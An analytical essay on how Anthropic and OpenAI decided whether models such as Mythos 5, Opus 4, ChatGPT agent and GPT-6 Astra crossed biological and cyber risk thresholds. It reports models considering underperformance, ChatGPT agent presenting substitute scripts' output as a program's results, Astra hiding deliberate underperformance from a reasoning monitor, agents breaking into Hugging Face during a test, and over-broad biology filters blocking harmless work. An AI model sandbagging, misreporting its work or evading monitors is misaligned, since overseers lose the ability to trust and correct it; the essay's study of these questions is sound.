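Anthropic describes both CB-2 tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the skills they concern. If Mythos 5 had failed them, Anthropic could have cited the failure as evidence that the model lacked those skills, but the model passed. On the virus-shell test, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten the standard protein model.

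Mythos 5 could probably score higher on the RNA test. It had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text a model processes. When Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts, it improved on every measure except prediction across the whole set of sequences.

The strongest sign that the model had crossed the threshold came from a planning exercise on a defensive problem. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

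Anthropic took the generalist teams' first and second places as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result makes a large remaining advantage for specialists unlikely, but six teams are too few to show much more. All six used the model, so the exercise also doesn't show how far apart they would have been without it.

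Anthropic weighed this evidence against the weaknesses its experts saw in Mythos 5. The model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered new. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

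The weaknesses in ideas and judgment are real evidence, but some of Anthropic's other reasons are less convincing. One is that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, but this doesn't show that the designs are bad. Another is that getting the best results from a model takes scientific skill and experience with language models. This is a good reason to doubt that a novice could use Mythos 5 effectively, but CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which can hire people with both.

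Anthropic found that the version without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). The company does not think this affected the conclusion, but the experts whose judgment determined that conclusion mostly worked with this version.

### Significant uplift without a crossing

In the same document, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the model can probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic's launch-day post said that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

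These statements, read literally, are consistent with the finding. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a rare specialist, and a model can make a team of specialists much faster without replacing any of them. In the launch post, "threshold" seems to have its everyday meaning.

However, the statements are consistent only under the threshold's current wording, which Anthropic adopted on 26 May, two weeks before the release. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model that significantly helps expert teams comes much closer to meeting that description, so Anthropic would have found a negative finding far harder to defend. Anthropic presents the change as a clarification that would "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz objects, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that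 the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise and excludes other ways it could help. His objection is sound, because an attack becomes more likely whether the model replaces an expert or makes one twice as productive.

Even under the new wording, the finding that the threshold hasn't been reached is in some tension with Anthropic's view that substituting for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". The finding can still hold because the definition covers the whole path from design to deployment. But if those few areas are the ones where attackers lack expertise, the model has removed the barrier that the threshold describes. Anthropic doesn't say which areas they are, and naming them might help an attacker.

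Despite the negative finding, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters that pass advanced biology questions to an older, weaker model, and planned to give vetted researchers access to the full capabilities. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and significantly uncertain. In August, it reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they had stopped too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

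### Claude Opus 5.5, cleared by comparison

By September, Anthropic was comparing new models with ones it had cleared only tentatively. It had judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5. In its *System Card* (2026) for that model, Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the threshold because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept the earlier model below it.

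This comparison is better than one of overall capability because it is based on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. A clear improvement in original ideas or strategic judgment would invalidate it, even if every average score stayed the same. But it covers only "several" of those weaknesses, so Opus 5.5 may have improved on some of the others. The comparison also can't make Anthropic more certain about Opus 5.5 than it was about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology filters as the Fable models, which makes sense if it is similarly unsure of both findings.

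Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design, the firm behind the rice exercise, as outside testers of the model before release. But METR looked at AI research rather than biology, and it cautions that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its evaluation can't support the CB-2 finding.

### Alert thresholds and the burden of proof

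Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold but recorded it as not having crossed it. Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold to record near misses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cybersecurity in June 2025.

After an alert, a developer can no longer cite the warning test as evidence that the model is below the threshold. The developer needs either a harder test that the model fails or a judgment that the remaining gap between the model and the threshold is large enough. Outsiders also learn from the alert that the model came close to the threshold, which they couldn't learn from "not reached" alone.

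A short article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make developers more likely to declare that a threshold has not been crossed, and that intermediate warning levels would lead them to treat missing evidence as a reason for caution. This is plausible when a developer has to prove a crossing before it acts. But a warning level changes little unless reaching it requires the developer to act, for example by adding safeguards or finishing further tests by a set date.

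Anthropic gets a similar effect at CB-1 by treating a strong new model as having CB-1 capabilities unless there is "compelling evidence to the contrary". It has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having them too. At CB-2 the default is the opposite, so a model with strong evidence on both sides is treated as below the threshold. If Anthropic had applied its CB-1 rule at CB-2, it would probably have treated Mythos 5 as over the threshold, because its evidence that the model had not crossed was far from compelling.

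### Judgment that outsiders cannot check

These decisions were already becoming difficult in 2025. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's choice to keep Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision". He later complained that, by Opus 5, Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were fully saturated and the company was "going on vibes".

The biology findings have a similar weakness. The chemical-weapons trial for Mythos 5 compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. A few people's impressions can therefore strongly affect the results, and the system card only summarizes those impressions. Outsiders can't read the plans or have different experts grade them. They can judge whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from its description of the evidence, but not whether that description is fair.

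Anthropic's best reply is that it published the evidence against its own conclusion, including the exercise that most strongly suggested the model had crossed the threshold. It also says that the exact finding matters less to its overall assessment when it already has the safeguards needed to keep risk low. This is largely true for the public version of Mythos 5, which had stricter biology filters even though Anthropic found that the threshold had not been reached.

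But safeguards can have gaps too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Some skilled users also have worrying aims. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that a scientist used Claude in May 2026 to prepare a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body and has banned the accounts involved.

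Filters also do nothing once someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt. It did not think such states were prioritising these attempts. Outsiders cannot check that judgment either, and it concerns the kind of well-resourced actor that Anthropic believes the model could significantly help.

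## Treating a model as over a threshold before the evidence is conclusive

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. The designation determines which safeguards apply without establishing what the model can do. Anthropic made one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI made one for ChatGPT agent that July.

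### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. Anthropic could keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, only by showing that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after foreseeable improvements in prompting, software and further training. Staff had to do four things:

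- map the most likely and most serious routes to harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it;
- forecast how far scores might rise before the next full round of tests.

If staff could not make this case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply ASL-3 and then check that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic expected to end up in this position, and warned in a footnote of a possibly long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

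Anthropic began preparing stronger protections before it knew how Claude Opus 4 would score. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to launch under ASL-2, but it had improved on tasks used as proxies for weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next frontier model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to find faults in them that would take time to fix.

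The tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results. The planning trial's result was too close to Anthropic's limit to rule the capability out, and several outside testers told the company that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tried before. But the model failed a test of designing virus DNA that gene-synthesis companies would not recognise. It produced some fragments that would assemble and some that got past screening, but none that did both.

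Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under ASL-2. Their results show how much judgment went into separating the two:

| Test | Result that points to safety | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | 2.8 times or less | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
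| Weapons questions, better than experts | Fewer than 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The two models fell on the same side of every pass mark in this table. Both stayed within the limit on the planning trial and the weapons questions, and both scored too high on the virology tasks for those tests to rule the capability out. Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 4 scored below 0.80, the mark that would rule the capability in. But its policy required evidence that the model lacked the capability, and a score between the rule-out and rule-in marks was supposed to lead to further evaluation.

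Anthropic had other reasons to treat Sonnet 4 differently. Specialists at Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. It also showed lower uplift, although the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision. The decision was reasonable, but it treated Sonnet 4 as below the threshold despite the kind of doubt that had led Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as over it.

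Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 "precautionary" and "provisional". It had ruled out a need for ASL-4 but had not determined whether the model required ASL-3. The early decision to prepare was voluntary, but once staff could not rule the threshold out, the policy required ASL-3. In its announcement, Anthropic instead presented the measure as erring on the side of caution, which it said the policy allowed.

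### What ASL-3 added

ASL-3 consists of protections against misuse and theft. The misuse protections focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Anthropic chose this focus because an attacker who needs help over a long process would gain little from a trick that extracts a single fact.

The main defence is a set of classifiers, language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of answers. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but bear on weapons, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. When Anthropic reran the biology questions from its general safety tests with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked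 every harmful response.

Those questions were mostly single requests rather than determined attacks, and outside researchers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic then fixed. The company therefore added slower monitoring that looks for harmful conversations after they happen, paid people to report universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. When a new jailbreak appears, staff can have a model write many variations on it and train a classifier to block them, which they expected to take days to weeks. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions from some of the filters.

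The security half includes more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are large enough that a speed limit makes them slow to steal. In a hypothetical case, a thief who could move only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm would need over 11 days to copy a terabyte. Anthropic described its first speed limits as preliminary.

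### The commitments that changed before the release

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop. According to Anthropic's record of changes, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change the company called a minor revision.

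Anthropic's policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights, which makes the change look larger. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for them, and Anthropic promised further improvements to its defenses against them. The change made the standard easier to meet just before it applied, though the timing does not prove that the company would have failed the earlier standard.

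Anthropic was also criticized over a 2023 promise to define each level by the time it reached the previous one. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company was now using ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4.

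That reply is partly right. Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4 in an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. By March 2025 it had added one such capability, substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and had promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved up a level. It also tested Claude Opus 4 against the new threshold. But Obsolete noted that the original promise had included detailed tests to give early warning, and that the 2025 policy left them out. The policy also left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update, so Anthropic would have had no written standard to apply if Opus 4 had needed them.

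Obsolete also asked how much a commitment matters if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic answered that it has a defined process in which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. Obsolete updated its article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, discussed the change. Still, a reader who had relied on the 2023 promise would have had to open that copy to learn that the promise no longer held.

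### ChatGPT agent

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology, and described the safeguards it was preparing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate a browser, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated the model as High, its first such designation in biology, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

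The evidence supports that description. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten difficult biology questions that required searching the literature, while the older o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap overstates the general difference between the models. The agent did no better than its predecessors on virology questions with images. It scored higher than they did on fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%.

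Tests of longer tasks were no clearer. In a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, the agent got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models, but it succeeded only in part. When asked to use a protein-design program, it could not install it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with it found that it could combine background, experimental design and practical advice in one answer better than earlier models could.

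OpenAI based its decision on the trend in these results across several models. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was slightly better, so OpenAI guarded against "frog-boiling", in which small gains add up. When the earlier model is already close to the threshold, even a small improvement is a reason to add safeguards.

The High threshold concerns novices, but OpenAI's safeguards also covered experts, because its specialists worried that experts might use the model to modify and spread known pathogens. The company trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical advice on dual-use biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI can ban users who seek such content, and may report extreme cases to the police.

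OpenAI published test results for each of these layers. The model gave a safe response to 87.9% of prompts written by biology PhDs who were trying to defeat it. The classifier caught 96% of the biology content in a sample that resembled ordinary traffic. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. If the failures were independent and the rates carried over to the same prompts, the share of attacks that got through everything would be

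$$0.121 \times (1 - 0.960 \times 0.838) \approx 0.024,$$

or about 2.4%. The true figure could be much higher, because a disguise that fools the model may fool the monitor as well. An attacker can also try repeatedly, which is why OpenAI needs the account bans. Its own threat model assumes that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, and this gives the company time to notice.

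### From one model to a default, and from biology to cyber

After its provisional decision about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made it normal practice to presume, as a precaution, that a strong new model has the CB-1 capability. It applied this presumption to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026, although it had kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in 2025.

OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in that area. High in cybersecurity covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

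Less than seven months earlier, OpenAI's models had been well short of this. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent could attack two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online shop. The agent could not complete either attack unaided, even with 12 attempts, or when given a rough plan. It succeeded only after the testers supplied part of the solution code. A developer that had waited until its cybersecurity results first became ambiguous would have had little time to build safeguards.

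In cybersecurity, a precautionary filter that stops attacks also obstructs people who are trying to repair software, because security staff look for the same weaknesses as attackers. Many ordinary users of a coding model would notice a block on security testing, while few would notice one on virology. Uncertainty about a model's capabilities should also be easier to reduce in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can run an attack on a simulated network and see whether it works, but nobody can safely test a whole biological attack.

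A High finding in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model itself acting against instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex later became the subject of a legal complaint over whether OpenAI had done enough to meet this requirement. A developer that designates a model as High as a precaution may therefore still disagree with outsiders about which safeguards must follow.

### How likely a crossing has to be

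A simple calculation shows why a developer might add safeguards even when it thinks a model is probably below the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *L* the loss if the developer misses a real crossing. If it designates the model, it wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. If it does not, it suffers *L* with probability *p*. Designation has the lower expected cost when

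$$(1-p)\,C < p\,L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as needless safeguards, so that *C* = 1 and *L* = 50. The cut-off probability is then 1/51, or about 2%. A developer that was 95% sure its model was below the threshold should still treat the model as over it, because the remaining 5% chance exceeds the cut-off. If a missed crossing were only ten times as bad, the cut-off would be about 9%, and if the two were equally bad, it would be 50%.

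*L* is the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model without the safeguards, so it already allows for most such models never leading to an attack. It should count only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they stop half the harm, *L* falls from 50 to 25 and the cut-off rises to 1/26, or nearly 4%. The case for precaution is therefore weaker when the safeguards are weak, although the better response is usually to improve them.

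A developer can also use the rule to work out how much evidence it needs before it can do without safeguards. In the earlier invented example, a model's failure on a good test lowered the chance that it was dangerous from 30% to 5%, which is still above a cut-off of 2%. A second failure on an equally good and independent test would lower the chance to below 1%. When models pass every available test, the developer has no such evidence and the probability stays high. Poor tests therefore lead to more designations even if models have not become more dangerous.

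No developer can measure these quantities with much confidence, and the result depends on whose losses are counted. The company and its customers pay for needless safeguards, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack. If the company counts only a fiftieth of that harm as its own loss, *L* falls to 1 and the cut-off rises from 2% to 50%. A profit-seeking developer could therefore follow the rule exactly and still take far too little precaution. Public commitments and legal duties can make it count more of the harm.

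### What precaution gains and what it costs

The strongest practical argument for acting early is that safeguards take time to build. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company had found that a released model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, it would have had to find temporary measures that gave equal assurance. Failing that, it would have had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also have had to pause training of any comparable or stronger model until the security was in place. Those consequences give a company a strong motive to decide that the evidence is inconclusive. If the safeguards are already running, an unwelcome finding disrupts the company much less, and its staff can judge the evidence more honestly.

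Using safeguards early also exposes their faults. Anthropic tested its classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 in a paid contest before relying on them for Opus 4. Other gaps appeared only after the safeguards were in use. For example, contractors' conversations went without biological-weapons filters for almost a year after the activation. It is better to find such a gap while the model may still be below the threshold, but the gap also shows that a company can announce a standard without meeting it everywhere.

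Precautionary safeguards also restrict legitimate users. The public version of ChatGPT agent withholds detailed practical help with high-risk dual-use biology, a category in which OpenAI includes work on vaccines and medicines. On OpenAI's set of difficult examples, about 35% of the content that the reasoning monitor flagged was harmless, though the rate in ordinary use may differ. OpenAI said it chose to block some safe requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It planned a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access, which helps established institutions more than students or small laboratories.

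Anthropic judged in February 2026 that ASL-3 had proved feasible "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is good evidence that *C* is small for Anthropic, but weak evidence about the burden on researchers whose questions went unanswered. The company's decision in August to cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% suggests that this burden had been considerable for that model. It also shows that a developer can reduce the burden without giving up the designation, by making the filters more precise.

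Another drawback is that outsiders learn less from the designation than they might think. With a cut-off of 2%, a developer would give the same label to a model with a 3% chance of having crossed the threshold and to one with a 90% chance. Press coverage can obscure this uncertainty. The subtitle of an Obsolete article called Claude Opus 4 a model that Anthropic had "classified as risky", although the article explained that the company had not reached a definite conclusion. Readers may also stop treating the label as news if every new model carries it.

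Anthropic came to see this as a weakness. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that it couldn't make a strong case while it was unsure whether its model had crossed one. Its example did have some influence, since several companies adopted similar classifiers. Losing a clear signal is still not a good reason to leave the safeguards off. A developer could keep much of the signal by publishing its estimate of *p*, even as a rough range, and the evidence that would change its mind.

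### Whether the question is ever settled

Neither company appears to have since determined whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic promised in May 2025 to keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. In February 2026 it still described the evidence on biology as ambiguous. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent explains why the company made the designation but sets no date for reviewing it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI later made a definite finding at the higher, Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, but that does not show whether the much earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High.

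The decision rule helps explain why these questions stay open. Once a developer has applied the safeguards, the most a perfect test can do is let it avoid the cost of unnecessary ones. With *p* at 10% and the same invented costs as before, that saving is worth at most 0.9 in expectation. If the safeguards were off, the same test would be worth up to 5, because it could prevent a missed crossing. Precaution therefore removes most of the developer's reason to pay for a large trial. By the time the trial ends, customers have usually moved on to a newer model that needs its own assessment.

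To withdraw the designation under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to make the case it could not make at release, that the model was below the threshold. That case would have had to cover routes to harm, tests, elicitation and likely improvements. A high-quality trial in which novices gained almost nothing from the model would help, but it would have to be larger than the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, which could not rule out that the models nearly doubled novices' success.

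A developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that rival models now offer the same help, either, because both companies measured uplift against the tools available in a fixed past year. These fixed baselines prevent a series of companies from each excusing its model by comparing it to the previous one, but they also mean that a model keeps its designation after the capability becomes common.

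A developer could withdraw a designation more easily if it planned for this at the start. It could name the result that would clear the model, set a date for the next review, and have people outside the product teams judge the evidence. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but that review covered whether they were still suitable and working properly. The company could also have used it to consider whether the model still needed them. A developer might reasonably keep the security controls anyway, because the same systems will soon hold the weights of a stronger model. For the filters, a regular review would give users who lost access to harmless answers some chance of regaining it.

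## Moving from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding on cyber capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it announced that the model had reached it. OpenAI could give a firm answer partly because a successful attack on real software needs much less interpretation than a score on a biology test.

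### What the threshold requires

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" and do so "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw the software's maintainers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. A hardened system has extra defences, so an attacker who finds one flaw still can't get far.

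The second condition is met if the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. For example, a user might name an organisation and the data they want, and the model would plan and carry out everything else. OpenAI's definition of novelty includes new ways of controlling machines after breaking into them, as well as the use of unknown flaws.

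The High threshold, which OpenAI had applied to its models since GPT-5.3-Codex in February, requires success only against "reasonably hardened" targets. The Critical threshold is much more demanding, and the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it "sounds extremely high". The Critical threshold is also imprecise, because OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened".

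### From August to September

OpenAI reached its provisional view on the evening of 6 August, after several days of strong test results and expert assessments. The next day, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

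OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new security standard.

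The possible Critical finding was only one reason for this. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed that incident. Only two narrower measures clearly came from the August assessment. OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and it required Astra to be monitored whenever it used tools.

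OpenAI still wrote on 18 August that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company "had determined" that the model presented a Critical risk, which put the definite finding two weeks too early.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced the finding four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on 3 September but withheld the most advanced cyber functions from most users.

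This order matters because, after a Critical finding, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but never stopped it. That doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI announced the finding together with its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. But a company can choose when such a halt begins by choosing when to make the finding. OpenAI used the provisional period to strengthen its safeguards, which is better than waiting for certainty.

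OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. *Path to Astra* lists the safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient, but gives no general standard for the Critical level that an outsider could check them against.

### The evidence behind the finding

OpenAI says it gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations after its August statement. It doesn't date each test, so an outsider can't tell which result led it to change its finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets".

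OpenAI probably added one of the tests, a new version of ExploitBench. The original is a public benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra had scored 100% on it, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI built the new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

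The most important evidence came from attacks on real products, which OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke through the defences of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

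OpenAI also published results from Irregular, an outside security company, and from several benchmarks:

| Test | Source of the test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (SRE-Bench, four attempts) | Public benchmark | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's internal systems (Sandbox Bench) | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
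| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| "Elite" challenges in FrontierCyber | Irregular | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own tests. The two may have used different targets, given the model different amounts of time, or defined "hardened" differently. Irregular's sample is also small. If the seven Elite challenges are a random sample of such problems, failing all seven is compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%, because a model with that rate would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05).

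The evidence fits some parts of the first condition better than others. Astra found unknown flaws in hardened products and built working attacks with very little human help. But OpenAI describes only two such targets, which may not count as "many". Irregular also reports zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, though not in fully hardened systems. OpenAI's summary of its finding says "many well-protected systems" and omits the condition's reference to all severity levels.

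OpenAI therefore had to generalise from a few successes. That was reasonable, because a model that can defeat a current browser in under two days can probably defeat many systems with weaker defences. Waiting for it to break into many critical systems would have delayed the finding without making anyone safer.

### Whether an outsider could reproduce it

An outsider could repeat only part of this work. Anyone can obtain the public benchmarks, but the standard version of Astra refuses most of the relevant tasks. *Path to Astra* reports results for Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access for vetted security workers, so an outside tester would need similar access.

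Nobody can repeat the browser and operating-system tests from the published account. OpenAI withheld the product names, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because many systems might still have the flaws. It reported the flaws to the maintainers, who can confirm that they are real. Once repairs are widely installed, OpenAI could publish the names and dates. To show that Astra had worked without expert help, it would also have to let someone examine the session records.

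The UK's AI Security Institute later independently tested related abilities. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra took over a simulated company network in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error had placed the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, though still without login details.

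UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the test also ran without cyber safeguards, on a network with no cloud services, real users or security team. The institute still thought its results were more likely to understate the models' abilities than overstate them. The results are good evidence that Astra can carry out long attacks by itself, which is relevant to the second condition, but they don't confirm what OpenAI reported about the browser and the operating system.

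### What changed in practice

The largest changes were inside OpenAI. The company encrypted saved copies of Astra, limited who could use them, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it for ordinary work. Automated monitors examine Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

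OpenAI reported a weakness in these monitors. When it told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that could read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The same monitor caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a different test, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions detected every attack on a decoy system. Monitoring is therefore more dependable when the action itself looks suspicious. The weakness makes low scores in other areas less reassuring, but it doesn't undermine the Critical finding, because Astra could not have faked a working exploit.

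The main change for users was that access came in stages. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue. In its tests of useful security work, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such exploits to check whether a flaw is serious enough to repair first, so those without special access lose that tool.

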